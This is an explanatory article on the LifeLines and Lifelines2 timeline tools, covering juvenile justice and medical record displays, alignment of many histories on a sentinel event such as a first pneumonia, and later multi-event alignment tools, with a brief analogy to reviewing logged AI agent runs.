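# LifeLines and the alignment of event histories on a sentinel event

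## Event histories and the difficulty of comparing them

An event history records what happened to one person and when. A medical history includes diagnoses and prescriptions, and a legal history includes arrests and hearings. LifeLines and Lifelines2, two programs from the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, display these histories. LifeLines shows one person's history, and Lifelines2 shows many people's histories together. The question that motivated its design was whether, among patients who had both pneumonia and asthma, the asthma came before or after the first pneumonia.

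Wang, Plaisant et al. (2008) use this question in *Aligning Temporal Data by Sentinel Events* to illustrate a difficulty that colleagues at Harvard Medical School had described to them. Some of the Harvard work was observational research, which studies a disease or treatment using data that hospitals have already collected. The rest was recruitment for clinical trials, for which Harvard received more than 600 requests a year from researchers looking for suitable participants. An analyst would search the database for certain diagnoses, treatments or complaints, then read through the results one patient at a time to identify possible candidates. Both kinds of work required someone to read many patient histories and work out what had happened in what order.

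### Searching the database and reading the dates

The database search tools of the time handled the order of events badly. The patient data for Lifelines2 came from i2b2, a query system under development at Harvard and its hospital partner, Partners HealthCare. Wang (2010) points out in *Interactive Visualization Techniques for Searching Temporal Categorical Data* that the standard i2b2 interface could find patients with pneumonia *and* asthma but could not search for pneumonia *after* asthma. Amalga, the record system that Wang's physician collaborators used, let them filter on values but not on time order.

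General query languages such as SQL can express the order of events, but even a simple request can require a complicated query. One of Wang's examples is a search for graduate students who proposed a dissertation and later defended it without submitting a paper in between. The SQL query has to build two sets of students and subtract one from the other.

A competent programmer could write a query that sorts the pneumonia patients into those who had asthma before the pneumonia and those who had it after. An analyst at this stage usually also wants to know how long before the pneumonia the asthma occurred, whether it returned afterwards, and whether the search included patients who do not belong. Wang and colleagues accept that only statistical analysis can establish that a pattern is real. They wanted a tool for the step before that, when the analyst looks through the histories for faults in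 the query and for patterns worth testing.

Databases usually return a table for that step. In *Temporal Summaries*, Wang, Plaisant and colleagues (2009) argue that a table doesn't make it easy to see the order of events or how common they are. Three invented patients illustrate the problem with order.

| Patient | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A | Asthma diagnosis | 3 February 2003 |
| A | Pneumonia diagnosis | 20 February 2003 |
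| A | Asthma diagnosis | 11 November 2004 |
| B | Pneumonia diagnosis | 14 June 1999 |
| B | Asthma diagnosis | 2 July 1999 |
| B | Pneumonia diagnosis | 9 January 2002 |
| C | Asthma diagnosis | 30 December 2005 |
| C | Pneumonia diagnosis | 4 January 2006 |

To place patient B, a reader has to notice that there are two pneumonias, pick the earlier one, find the asthma and subtract 14 June from 2 July. Patient C's two diagnoses are in different years, so it takes a moment to see that they are five days apart. This is not hard for three patients with eight events in total. For several hundred patients, each with dozens of events in many categories, the same arithmetic becomes slow, and there is no visible sign when a reader makes a mistake.

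The Maryland group had already met this problem outside medicine. For *LifeLines*, Plaisant, Milash and colleagues (1996) worked with the Maryland Department of Juvenile Justice, where about 600 employees processed more than 50,000 cases a year through screens of codes and dates. Delays were hard to spot in the tables, and data entry errors often went unnoticed. At a training session, the researchers heard that the trick was to find "the magic case", the one case in a youth's file that happened to contain a lot of the information.

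*Viewing personal history records* (Alonso, Rose and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment that supports the complaint. Its 36 participants answered questions about personal histories using either a static LifeLines display or a table. They answered much faster with the timeline, mainly on questions that required comparing intervals of time or connecting one category of event with another. The pneumonia and asthma question requires both. The static timeline also had weaknesses, including in showing precise dates, which a table gives directly.

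### Many patients on one calendar

One way to compare many event histories is to stack their timelines under a common calendar. Lifelines2 does this when it first opens a set of records. It gives each patient a horizontal strip, marks each diagnosis with a colored triangle, and fits the whole range of dates to the width of the screen. Wang and colleagues show a sample of pneumonia and asthma patients in this form. A viewer can see at once that the two diagnoses tend to occur together, but cannot tell which came first.

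The reason is the scale of the calendar, which must run from 1999 to the end of 2006 to cover the three invented patients. On a drawing area 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers almost three days. Patient A's 17 days between asthma and pneumonia take up about six pixels. Patient C's five days take up less than two, so Patient C's triangles overlap.

Zooming in on January 2006 separates patient C's triangles but moves the pneumonias of patients A and B off the screen, because those occurred in other years. As Wang describes, the analyst then zooms in on one patient's first pneumonia, inspects the events around it, zooms out to find the next patient's, and zooms in again. Scrolling sideways at the magnified scale is no better, because at ten pixels per day the example's eight years span 29 screens.

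Wang and colleagues argue that constant zooming and panning disrupts the analyst's visual memory as well as taking time. Someone looking at the fortieth patient has to remember what the previous 39 looked like, and at what scale, because no two of them may ever appear side by side at a readable size. The argument is reasonable, although the motivating example is close to a worst case for the calendar, because the two diagnoses fall near each other within each history while the patients fall ill years apart. If the asthma typically came a decade before the pneumonia, the fitted overview would show the order without any zooming. If all the patients had caught pneumonia in the same winter, a single zoom would work for all of them, and the calendar would be the right frame for studying the outbreak. The difficulty grows with the ratio between the span of the whole calendar and the gap that the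 analyst cares about. That ratio is often large in hospital data, where admissions span years and complications follow within days.

### Records, events and relative time

A *record* is the set of time-stamped events that belong to one person. An *event category* is a named type of event, such as "asthma diagnosis". Patient A's record contains three events in two categories. Categories are names, whereas stock prices and heart-rate traces consist of measurements. A laboratory value can enter a record if someone first converts it to a name. For example, the 2009 version of Lifelines2 displays results of a blood test for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, as "high", "normal" or "low".

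A *point event* has a single time stamp, while an *interval* has a start and an end. In the juvenile justice records, a case worker's review of a youth's progress was a point event, and a stay in a detention center was an interval. LifeLines drew both. Lifelines2 accepts only point events, according to the University of Maryland's *Lifelines2* project page. Asthma can last for months or years, yet Lifelines2 shows it as a triangle at the time the diagnosis was recorded. An answer of "asthma first" to the opening question therefore means that the asthma *diagnosis* has the earlier time stamp, though the patient may have been wheezing for a year before it.

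A *sentinel event* is the event an analyst chooses as the common reference point for comparing records, here the first pneumonia. *Relative time* is time counted before or after the sentinel event instead of by the calendar. In relative time, patient A's first asthma diagnosis falls at minus 17 days, patient B's at plus 18 and patient C's at minus 5. Asthma therefore came before pneumonia for A and C and after it for B. Lifelines2 displays records in relative time through *alignment*, which shifts every record in time so that its sentinel event falls on the same vertical line.

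The order of events relative to the sentinel event depends on which pneumonia is chosen. Patient B's asthma diagnosis comes after the first pneumonia but two and a half years before the second, in January 2002.

Hospital safety bodies use "sentinel event" in a different sense. The Joint Commission, which accredits American health care organizations, has had a formal policy on sentinel events since 1996. Its *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) defines the term as a patient safety event that reaches a patient, results in death, severe harm or permanent harm, and does not stem primarily from the natural course of the patient's illness. Surgery on the wrong patient and the discharge of an infant to the wrong family both qualify. The health care organization must analyze the causes and prepare a plan of correction within 45 business days. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Policy and Procedures*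 explains that these events are called "sentinel" because they signal a need for immediate investigation and response.

In Lifelines2, "sentinel event" does not imply harm or fault. A first pneumonia can be a sentinel event, even though it is usually part of the natural course of an illness, which the safety definition excludes. When Wang and colleagues tested the program on graduate school records, one of the sentinel events was a student's dissertation proposal.

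### From patient histories to agent runs

Plaisant and colleagues presented LifeLines in 1996, and Lifelines2 followed in 2008. In 2009 the Maryland group added temporal summaries, which are bar charts under the records that count events in each period. Case studies of the program's medical use appeared in 2011. The authors usually spell the first program LifeLines and the second Lifelines2, though the project page also has "LifeLines2".

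AI agents now produce the same kind of data as patient histories. An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. An *agent run* is one attempt at a task, in which the model repeatedly writes some reasoning, takes an action and receives the result until it finishes or stops. The surrounding software can log each step with its time, and this log is a record in the sense defined above, with one run in place of one person. Its event categories might include "file edited", "test failed" and "permission requested". Most of these are point events, but a command that takes ten minutes to execute is an interval.

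Wang recalls a series of timeline tools from the late 1980s and early 1990s for debugging parallel programs, in which several processes run at the same time and exchange messages. One of them, the Interactive Distributed Debugger, gave each process its own row, ran time from left to right and drew messages as lines between the rows. Such displays helped programmers find anomalies and bottlenecks within a single execution, but did not address how to handle two hundred executions of the same task.

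A *reviewer*, a person who reads agent runs to find out what happened and why, is in that situation. Suppose many runs of one programming task have failed, and the reviewer suspects a change to a configuration file. The reviewer wants to know whether the agent edited the file before or after the first failed test. This question has the same form as the one about asthma and pneumonia, and the runs are hard to compare for a similar reason. One run may reach its first failed test after two minutes and another after three hours, so the events of interest are far apart on a shared timeline. Aligning the runs on the first failed test would bring these events together.

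The medical work makes it plausible, but does not prove, that lining up many runs on one event helps a reviewer see what went wrong. A first pneumonia diagnosis means roughly the same thing in every patient's record, so the events around it are worth comparing. A first failed test might come from a serious misunderstanding in one run and a typo in the next, and in a third the agent might have expected the test to fail. A reviewer also wants to find a cause, whereas the asthma question was only about the order of events.

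## LifeLines: one person's record on one screen

LifeLines was designed for case workers at the Maryland Department of Juvenile Justice, who read one record at a time. They decide what should happen to a young person after someone, usually the police, files a complaint, so they need to know where the youth is now and what the department has already tried. In the department's system of the mid-1990s, that information was spread across dozens of text screens.

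The project ran from August 1994 to December 1996. According to the University of Maryland's *User Interfaces for Juvenile Justice Information Systems*, the researchers began by observing users of the system, interviewing users and managers, and surveying 300 users about how satisfied they were with it. From this work, they suggested short-term improvements to the existing screens and longer-range proposals, including LifeLines.

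The records were hard to read partly because clerks, field workers and detention staff in different places added to the same record over months or years, with little contact with one another. Plaisant and colleagues wanted a display that would fit the whole record on one screen, open any document behind it in one or two clicks, and show urgent information without a click.

### The sample youth record

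The 1996 paper demonstrates the design on an invented youth called Bart Simpson, whose record covers about a year. Time runs from left to right, with today at the right end. The screen is divided into horizontal bands with alternating background colors, one for each *facet*, or group of related events. Bart's record has four facets: cases, placements, case worker assignments and reviews. Within a band, lines represent intervals and icons represent point events.

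The top band contains four lines, one for each case. Bart's first case was for breaking and entering. The department handled it informally, without going to court, and closed it after three months. It also handled a second breaking and entering case informally. The third case, an auto theft, went to court, and Bart was found delinquent, the juvenile equivalent of guilty. The fourth line, for an attempted murder, reaches the right end of the timeline because that case is still open.

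The placements band shows where the department has sent Bart. He spent time in a drug abuse program, and after the auto theft finding he went to Cheltenham, a residential treatment center. He is now at Waxter, a detention center, because of the attempted murder case. The next band names the workers responsible for him over time, and the bottom band has an icon for each review of his needs or progress. A reader can look down the right edge of the screen to see that Bart has one open case, is in detention at Waxter and has a case worker named Brown.

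The thickness of a case line shows how serious the alleged offense is. Underage drinking would be a very thin line, auto theft is a medium one and attempted murder is a thick one. Color shows how far the case has gone. The auto theft line gets darker when the case goes to court and darker again when the court finds Bart delinquent. The attempted murder line is thick but pale because that case is still undecided. Readers can tell an accusation from a finding if they remember what thickness and color each mean.

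The lines do not show whether the drug abuse program was part of the auto theft case or of a breaking and entering case. Clicking on the program highlights the related case, which is breaking and entering, and the worker assigned to it. Clicking on a review icon opens the text of the review, and clicking on a worker's name brings up contact details. The timeline therefore also serves as a large menu, with about 35 detail screens one step away from Bart's record. His name, age and picture appear above the timeline, along with buttons for subjects such as education and medical status. Critical keywords from those screens, such as "suicide risk", always stay visible.

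The display looks something like a Gantt chart, the bar chart that project managers use to schedule tasks. Plaisant and colleagues thought existing project charts were too limited for personal histories, which are not carefully planned series of tasks. A Gantt chart can show the dependencies between tasks because someone planned them, but a case worker reading a youth record often has to work out which events were connected.

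The highlighting depends on links between events, which Plaisant, Shneiderman and Mushlin (1998) describe in *An Information Architecture to Support the Visualization of Personal Histories*. Every event belongs to exactly one facet, and a *crosslink* connects related events in different facets, such as a placement and the case that led to it. The data can include the crosslinks, or the program can generate them on request by finding events that share a value, such as the same physician. Either way, mistakes in the data can make the crosslinks wrong. If a clerk files a placement under the wrong case, clicking on the placement will highlight the wrong case.

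### Fitting a large record on one screen

Many youth records have too many cases for this layout, and the designers expected that a medical record or a biography might need 50 or 100 lines. Plaisant and colleagues considered scroll bars, the usual solution, inadequate and possibly harmful for an overview, because users often forget to look at the rest of the image or do not realize that part of it is hidden. A case worker could then think that a youth with nine cases had only five. The designers therefore required the first view to cover the entire record, even if it had to leave out detail.

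When a record is too large for full labels, LifeLines moves the lines closer together and removes the text, producing what its designers called a *silhouette*. It still shows the number and severity of the cases, the type of each placement, and the number and dates of the reviews. Pointing at a line displays its label, and selecting the line displays the labels of everything related to it. The larger of the paper's two sample records, drawn as a silhouette, gives access to about 100 detail screens.

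For even larger records, they proposed a *shadow*, which also removes the blank space and the differences in thickness. It could fit hundreds of lines on a screen, but it would no longer show severity. It would keep color, which shows how far a case has gone. Bart's attempted murder case would be a pale line next to the darker line of his auto theft, so the most serious accusation in the record would be among the least noticeable marks.

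After seeing the overview, the user can look more closely at part of it. *Rescaling* stretches or compresses the time axis but not the vertical one. The designers were surprised by how many ways there were to control rescaling, and they found drawbacks in several. A scroll bar with two adjustable ends gave adequate control but was unfamiliar to users. A menu of fixed periods, such as a week or a month, suited some reviews but drew attention away from the data. Users can also expand and collapse facets like the headings of an outline, reorder them, and sort them by importance, name or date. Ordinary scrolling windows are acceptable at this stage because the user has already seen the extent of the record.

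The 1998 design added *aggregates*, which are groups of closely related events within one facet that the display can replace with a single summary event. For instance, if a patient has taken two beta blockers, the program can show the drugs separately when the user zooms in and merge them into one line labeled "beta blocker" when the user zooms out.

A summary can change the apparent timing of events. The 1998 paper includes a small sample file for an invented patient, Homer Simpson. The detailed entries give borderline diabetes from 22 March 1997, diabetes from 5 April and serious diabetes from 1 May. The summary entry is labeled "serious diabetes" and starts on 5 April, so someone who reads only the overview would date the serious stage almost four weeks too early and miss the borderline stage. The file is only a demonstration, and zooming in shows the correct dates, but a reader checking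 whether a drug came before or after the condition became serious could get the wrong answer from the overview.

The rules for summaries also raise questions of fairness. Plaisant and colleagues ask whether the summary of a youth's record should include a case that ended in acquittal, and if so, whether the label should name the alleged offense or just read "acquitted". They expect users to argue about such choices. They also point out that an organization may already have made the same choices for its tables, reports and statistics, so the problem is not specific to timelines.

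### Medical records

The first prototype read a simple input format, so the researchers could easily try it on other data, including their own résumés. Medical records seemed especially suitable because they fall naturally into sections and many of their measurements reduce to a few levels, such as normal or elevated blood pressure. Doctors also have good reason to want a summary. Plaisant and colleagues cite earlier work in which cardiac, pulmonary and renal clinics introduced record summaries, and by the second year hospital stays were a week shorter on average. Those summaries were not LifeLines displays, and a comparison over time cannot rule out other causes.

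The main medical example is a mockup of the record of a patient with diabetes who sprains his knee in early May. He sees his internist, who refers him to an orthopedist. He then gets a second opinion from Dr. Hansen, who recommends surgery, prescribes acetaminophen for the pain and later operates on the damaged ligament. As the knee heals, the line for the injury gets thinner, the dose of acetaminophen goes down and the physical therapy sessions get farther apart. Two future appointments appear in gray to the right of a dashed line that marks the current date.

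Meanwhile the patient develops an ear infection. The internist sees a penicillin allergy among the alerts at the top of the screen and prescribes a different antibiotic. Everything related to the knee is green and everything related to the ear is magenta, so a reader can follow either problem across the bands. In another version of the mockup, color identifies the physician, which makes it easy to find everything Dr. Wood did but no longer separates the knee from the ear.

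The medical and juvenile versions use the same kinds of marks with different meanings.

| Mark | Youth record | Medical record |
|---|---|---|
| Band | Cases, placements, assignments, reviews | For example problems, hospitalizations and medications |
| Line | A case, or a stay in a facility | An illness, or a course of a drug |
| Icon | A review | A consultation or a test |
| Line thickness | Severity of the alleged offense | Severity of the condition, or dose of the drug |
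| Color | How far the case has gone | The related condition, or the physician |

In 1995 the group began working with IBM's Watson Research Center and Kaiser Permanente Colorado, a health care provider. According to the University of Maryland's *LifeLines for Visualizing Patient Records*, their patient record system was one of very few at the time that combined notes, pharmacy data and test results from different sources. The group wrote a new version of LifeLines in Java and started testing it on clinical data from this system.

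The Java version separates the patient's history from its appearance. One set of data describes what happened, such as a drug order with its dose and physician. A control panel lets a user or a hospital's administrator decide which facets to show and what color and thickness mean. The program draws the lines and icons from these choices. A pediatrician might put immunizations at the top, while an administrator might replace the doctors' notes with insurance payments. This flexibility can confuse two people discussing the same patient, because a thick line could mean a severe illness on one screen and an expensive one on the other.

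In a case study with this version, the researchers displayed six months of the record of a patient with several medical problems at once. The timeline summarized 25 to 30 screens of the existing system. A reader could scan across it to follow one problem over time, or up and down to look for events that happened at the same time. Plaisant and colleagues report that feedback from 18 physicians was consistently positive. This is evidence that doctors found the display acceptable and easy to read, but the case study did not measure whether they made better decisions with it.

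The university's project page lists several later systems that use some of the same principles, including Harvard's i2b2 and PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients share their histories. The list comes from the designers of LifeLines, and it is better evidence that the general idea of a patient timeline spread than that later systems adopted every LifeLines feature.

### The review by juvenile justice staff

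About 60 people from the Department of Juvenile Justice tried the first prototype in an all-day review. They were social workers, supervisors and a few administrators from field offices, detention facilities and other parts of the department, and they varied in age and computer experience. Groups of four or five watched a 20-minute demonstration and then explored a few overviews that the researchers had prepared from real records. The researchers asked them what advantages and problems they saw and what information was missing.

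Most were very enthusiastic. They liked seeing more on one screen than the existing list of cases showed, and being able to open a review with a single click. The records also turned out to contain data entry errors that would have been hard to find in the text screens. Plaisant and colleagues explain that a timeline makes certain faults easier to see, such as a case left open by mistake, an overdue review or a court that is taking too long to decide. A forgotten case appears on a timeline as a line that runs to the present day, while in a table it is a blank closing date, which is easy to overlook.

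These observations are the most useful result of the review, because they concern what the display revealed in real records. The participants' enthusiasm is weaker evidence, because the designers chose the records and gave the demonstration themselves, and the participants were comparing a new prototype with a system they found frustrating.

A few participants worried that color and thickness would bias readers. In Bart's record, for example, the most prominent line is the attempted murder, the only serious charge still awaiting a decision. A hurried case worker may notice the line's thickness and miss its pale color. The discussion also turned to data quality, since a thick line looks just as definite when the entry behind it is uncertain or wrong. Plaisant and colleagues suggest that people may object less to unreliable data when it is buried in a system that is hard to navigate. They accepted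 the concern about color and thickness, and recommended using both carefully to avoid misleading overviews.

Participants also wanted to see future events, such as court hearings and the end of a probation, and exact dates, which are hard to read off a timeline. They asked for a way to enter data through the display. Some suggested marking informal groups of related cases. A youth who steals the radios from ten cars can end up with ten separate cases, which would look like a long criminal career on the timeline unless they were marked as related.

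### The experiment against a table

The review had no comparison group, but Alonso and colleagues compared a timeline with a table in an experiment and found that participants answered questions faster with the timeline. The layout probably explains part of the gain. To connect a placement with a case, a table reader has to find the right rows in two lists, while a timeline reader can look up and down the same part of the screen.

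In a memory test after the main task, participants who had used LifeLines remembered significantly more (p < .004). If the two displays were equally memorable, a difference at least this large would occur less than four times in a thousand. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference, but the result still matters for a case worker or doctor who reads a record and then goes into a meeting without it. LifeLines also scored higher on nine of the eleven questions in a satisfaction questionnaire.

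Alonso and colleagues concluded from a "first impression" test that LifeLines can reduce some of the biases of a summary in table form. A table can bias readers because it can give a minor offense and a serious one the same amount of space, and readers may pay most attention to whatever is at the top. But the test compared one whole display with another, so it did not test the narrower objection from the 60-user review. Testing that objection would require showing people the same timeline with and without the coding for severity, then asking what they thought of the youth.

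The experiment also used a static picture of LifeLines, without highlighting, rescaling or pop-up labels, so the gain in speed came from the layout alone. The lack of interaction may also explain some of the weaknesses the researchers found, including problems with overlapping events, the coding of attributes and precise dates. They proposed simple interactive features to address these. In the final prototype for the department, as Alonso and colleagues describe it, a box with the full label and dates appears when the user points at an event, and the user can zoom in for more detail. The lower part of the screen holds a text list of events, which the user can filter by type, for questions that are easier to answer from a table.

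### The limit of a single record

LifeLines lets a user reorder, sort and hide facets, stretch the time axis and change what the colors mean. Whatever the settings, the horizontal axis shows calendar time and the screen shows one person's record. The 1996 paper mentions that complex problems in child and family services may require a review of several related histories, but its techniques are all for making a single history easier to read.

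An analyst with 300 pneumonia patients would therefore have 300 LifeLines displays to look through. LifeLines scales each overview to that patient's dates, so a two-week gap could be an inch wide on one screen and invisible on the next. The group designed Lifelines2 to remove this limit.

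## How alignment on a sentinel event works

Lifelines2 loads all its records from one text file. Each line describes one event in three tab-separated columns: the record ID, the event category and the time stamp. An optional fourth column holds a note about the event. In Wang's example file of sports injuries, one line contains "Tom", "achilles tendinitis" and the date 8 July 2002. The time stamp can be a date alone or include the time down to the millisecond. The file has no header row, and its lines can be in any order.

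An analyst can easily produce such a file from a spreadsheet or a database export. The format has no column for the end of an interval, a measured value or a patient's age, but alignment needs only the three columns it does have.

The program sorts each record's events by time within each category, so it can quickly find, for example, a patient's second pneumonia. It treats two events in one record with the same category and time stamp as a single event. If the file gives only dates, two asthma attacks on the same day count as one.

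### The anchor and the shift

To align the records, the analyst chooses an event category and an occurrence number *k* from menus. The default is the first occurrence, *k* = 1. In each record, the program finds the time of the *k*-th event in that category. This time is the record's *anchor*, *a*. The program then subtracts the anchor from the time *t* of every event in the record:

relative time = *t* − *a*

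Alignment puts the sentinel event in each record at time zero. Every event in a record moves by the same amount, so the order of events and the gaps between them stay the same. Alignment changes only the positions of records relative to one another.

A record with fewer than *k* events in the chosen category has no anchor, so the program removes it from the display. The program keeps the original records in memory, and the analyst can restore the removed ones by undoing the alignment.

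Four new invented patients show the arithmetic. Their days count from the start of the data, and the sentinel event is the first pneumonia.

| Patient | Pneumonia | Asthma | Anchor | Relative time of asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 400 | Days 385 and 390 | 400 | −15 and −10 |
| B | Day 30 | Day 95 | 30 | +65 |
| C | Days 200 and 600 | Day 590 | 200 | +390 |
| D | None | Any | None | Not displayed |

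An analyst might want to know how many patients had asthma in the 30 days before their first pneumonia. Of the three patients on the screen, only patient A did. Including patient D would change the proportion from one in three to one in four, and dropping records like D's can bias a comparison.

Alignment changes the labels on the time axis from dates to relative times such as "−1 month" and "+1 month". Early versions of Lifelines2 marked the sentinel events with a thick vertical line. Wang later replaced it with a white band that takes up space on the screen but represents no time. The program moves events very close to the sentinel event to the sides of the band so that they no longer cover it. Readers therefore need to measure short gaps from the edge of the band.

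Wang and colleagues apply alignment to their sample of pneumonia and asthma patients, whose diagnoses were too close together to tell apart on a calendar time scale. After alignment and one zoom, five patients are in view, three of whom had an asthma diagnosis at the same time as the sentinel event or in the month before it. The category in that sample is "Pneumonia and influenza", so some of the sentinel events could be flu diagnoses.

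### Why one zoom serves every record

On a calendar axis, zooming in usually helps with only one patient at a time, because every record in the stack shows the same range of dates. To see 30 days on either side of each first pneumonia, the analyst needs days 370 to 430 for patient A, days 0 to 60 for patient B and days 170 to 230 for patient C. A single calendar view of all three has to cover days 0 to 430. After alignment, all three windows run from day −30 to day +30, so a 60-day view is enough.

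On a drawing area 1,000 pixels wide, the five days between patient A's two asthma diagnoses take up about 12 pixels in the 430-day view and 83 pixels in the 60-day view.

The analyst can then scroll down through the records without changing the scale.

The zoom helps only with events near the anchor. Patient C's asthma, at +390 days, is far beyond the right edge of the 60-day view, and a reader who never zooms out could conclude that C has no asthma. The aligned axis also does not show whether the patients fell ill in the same week or years apart. Lifelines2 has a setting that shows or hides calendar marks while the records are aligned, and the analyst can return to the calendar view from the same menu.

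### Later, last and all occurrences

The menu also lets users choose the second occurrence, the third and so on, or an occurrence counted backward from the last. The program represents this choice as a single number. A positive number is a position from the start of the record, a negative number is a position from the end, and zero means every occurrence.

Aligning on the second pneumonia leaves only patient C, because A and B each had one. Aligning on the last pneumonia keeps all three patients but moves C's anchor from day 200 to day 600, so C's asthma is at −10 days instead of +390. Aligning on the last occurrence is useful for questions about how something ended, such as what happened before each patient's final hospital admission.

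Wang added alignment on all occurrences after the 2008 experiment. The physicians who worked with him were sometimes interested in every heart attack in a patient's history. Many medical conditions are also defined as one event occurring within a certain number of days of another. For example, a doctor looking for kidney damage from the contrast dye used in some scans wants to check the two weeks after every scan, because the third scan can cause it as easily as the first.

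To align on all occurrences, the program copies a record once for each sentinel event and gives each copy its own anchor. Patients A and B still have one row each. Patient C has two, one aligned on the pneumonia of day 200 and the other on the pneumonia of day 600, with the anchor at zero in each. Both rows contain C's full history.

| Alignment | Rows on the screen | Rows with asthma in the month before |
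|---|---|---|
| First pneumonia | A, B, C | 1 of 3 |
| Second pneumonia | C | 1 of 1 |
| Last pneumonia | A, B, C | 2 of 3 |
| All pneumonias | A, B, C from day 200, C from day 600 | 2 of 4 |

All four results are correct, but they measure different things. One of three is the share of patients whose first pneumonia followed a recent asthma diagnosis. Two of four is the share of *pneumonias* that did, and reporting it as half of the patients would be a mistake. The copies also repeat events. Patient C's single asthma diagnosis appears at +390 days in one row and at −10 days in the other, so the screen shows five asthma triangles for four diagnoses.

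Two copies of one patient are easy to keep track of. In a larger data set, a patient with 12 pneumonias would fill 12 rows, so a pattern that seemed common might come from a few very sick people. Likewise, an agent run with 40 failed tests would fill 40 rows.

The copies can also strain the software. One hospital data set had 8,487 records and almost 70,000 events in which a patient received heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Aligning on all of them created almost 70,000 rows and overwhelmed Lifelines2. Wang reworked the program to build graphics only for the rows visible on screen.

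### Why the copies confused users

Analysts often align records to select some of them, then keep or remove the selected ones. Before Wang changed the design, the keep and remove commands acted on whole records even when the screen showed copies.

Suppose an analyst aligns the invented patients on all pneumonias and selects the two rows with asthma in the month before, which are A's row and C's row from day 600. If the analyst keeps the selected rows, the program keeps records A and C, so the unselected row for C's other pneumonia also stays on the screen. If the analyst removes the selected rows, the program removes all of record C, including the unselected row.

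Wang reports that users expected the commands to act on the copies, and he calls the mismatch a major design problem. The expectation was reasonable because each copy looked like a separate, selectable row. Users also had trouble interpreting the temporal summary, the bar chart under the records, when it counted events from copies. These problems came up while Wang was working with a physician on data about transfers between hospital rooms. He then changed the filters to operate on copies as well as records, so the results matched the screen. The analyst still has to decide whether patient C should count once or twice.

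### Earlier kinds of alignment

Researchers had lined up histories on a common reference point long before Lifelines2. Demographers use *Lexis diagrams*, which show each person's life as a diagonal line, with calendar date on the horizontal axis and age on the vertical axis. Everyone's fortieth birthday is at the same height, whatever year it fell in, so it is easy to compare the ages at which people married or died. However, the reference point is always birth, so a reader cannot switch it to marriage to see what happened afterward.

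Other displays line up data by calendar cycles. For example, a spiral timeline can make each turn one week long, so that all the Mondays are next to each other. This reveals weekly habits but doesn't help with pneumonia, which doesn't occur at regular intervals.

*ExperiScope* (Guimbretière, Dixon and Hinckley, 2007) describes a tool that comes closer to Lifelines2. It helps people who test new ways of interacting with a computer group and compare similar patterns of use. Users can also align the records of an experiment at chosen points in time but, as Wang and colleagues point out, they have to specify the point in each record by hand. This is manageable for a few records, but with 300 patients an analyst would have to mark 300 first pneumonias, then 300 more events to try a different alignment.

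Genome researchers align DNA fragments to find errors in how software has pieced them together. All the fragments come from the same DNA, so a mismatch is a sign of a mistake. Patient histories are mostly independent of one another, so analysts don't expect them to match and look for similarities among them.

Medical researchers already routinely counted time from a diagnosis or an operation. Wang and colleagues' Lifelines2 added the ability to change that reference point while looking at the data. The analyst states a rule, such as "first pneumonia", and the program finds the reference point in every record. Changing the rule realigns all the records at once. One purpose of the 2008 experiment was to measure the benefit of alignment, which earlier work had not done.

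Once analysts had opened the menu, they could switch sentinel events with the up and down keys. This convenience led analysts in the case studies Wang observed to try one sentinel event after another to see whether the distribution of some other event changed. Wang considered having the program search for useful alignments automatically, but it would need a definition of "interesting", such as a rise in one event category before the sentinel event and a rise in another after it. He thought the search would be more feasible if the analyst first chose a few important categories.

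### Aligning on more than one event

A single anchor lines up only one event in each record, which is a drawback for an analyst who wants to compare what happened between two events, such as a student's dissertation proposal and defense. One student might take six months and another three years, so if the proposals are aligned, the defenses will be scattered across the screen.

Wang sketched two ways to align on a sequence of events. One would squeeze the whole sequence into the vertical band that normally holds the sentinel event. He worried that this would clutter the band and give a false impression of how long the sequence had taken. The other would align the records on one event in the sequence and let the analyst choose a second event to align as well. This would distort time in the same way, but only if the analyst chose a second event.

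IDMVis, a tool for clinicians who treat type 1 diabetes, aligns on two events. It draws each day of a patient's data as a row, with meals and other events on top of the blood glucose readings. The clinician can line up two events, such as two meals, in every row. Because the time between them varies from day to day, the display needs some way to fit different durations into the same width. *Left justification* starts the intermediate events at the first anchor and leaves any spare room before the second. *Stretch justification* spreads them over the whole width. If the anchors are at times *a* and *b*, an event at time *t* appears at this fraction of the distance between them:

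position = (*t* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

Patient C's asthma, on day 590, lies 97.5% of the way (390/400) between pneumonias on days 200 and 600. If another patient had pneumonia on days 100 and 120 and asthma on day 110, that asthma would lie halfway between the two pneumonias. In both records the asthma came ten days before the second pneumonia, but the gap would look 20 times as wide in the second patient's row. The events stay in the correct order, but the same distance can represent different lengths of time in different rows.

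Zhang (2019), in *Evaluating Alignment Approaches in Superimposed Time-Series and Temporal Event-Sequence Visualizations*, tested both forms of two-event alignment on people recruited online. Each participant saw one form of two-event alignment, single-event alignment, or no alignment. The analysis excluded 46 people who seemed to be rushing, which left 62.

Participants with 14 days of data on the screen answered a question about the events between two anchors. With either form of two-event alignment, 71% answered correctly, compared with 25% with no alignment and 11% with single-event alignment. When asked about the length of time between the anchors, 88% answered correctly with no alignment, but only 36% did with stretch justification. Each group had only 14 to 18 people, so the percentages are rough. Both results are in the direction the geometry would suggest, because stretching makes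 the events between the anchors easier to compare but hides how far apart the anchors were.

Some later tools line up events by their order instead of on a common time axis. Magallanes, van Gemeren and colleagues (2019) note in *Analyzing Time Attributes in Temporal Event Sequences* that most tools still allow only one alignment event. An exception is Eventpad, which uses multiple sequence alignment, a method also used in genetics that inserts gaps into the sequences so that matching events fall in the same column. The user can adjust the penalty for gaps, and with a higher penalty the program tends to insert fewer of them, even if fewer events match.

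In Magallanes and colleagues' design, the user chooses several events to align. The program first groups records that contain exactly the same events in the same order, and leaves out rare sequences. It then places similar sequences close together by sorting them by *edit distance*, the number of events that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into another. It sorts them again whenever the user chooses new alignment events. For example, the sequences ABCDE and BCDFG share the events B, C and D. With all three aligned, the user can easily check whether they took longer in the sequence that began with A.

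Horizontal position now shows the order of events, so the display shows time with boxes instead. It draws one box for each event in a sequence, combining all the records that followed that sequence. A taller box represents more records, and a wider box represents a greater range of durations. Points inside the box can show how long individual events lasted and at what hour they happened, restoring some detail that an average would hide, such as a single patient's three-hour wait.

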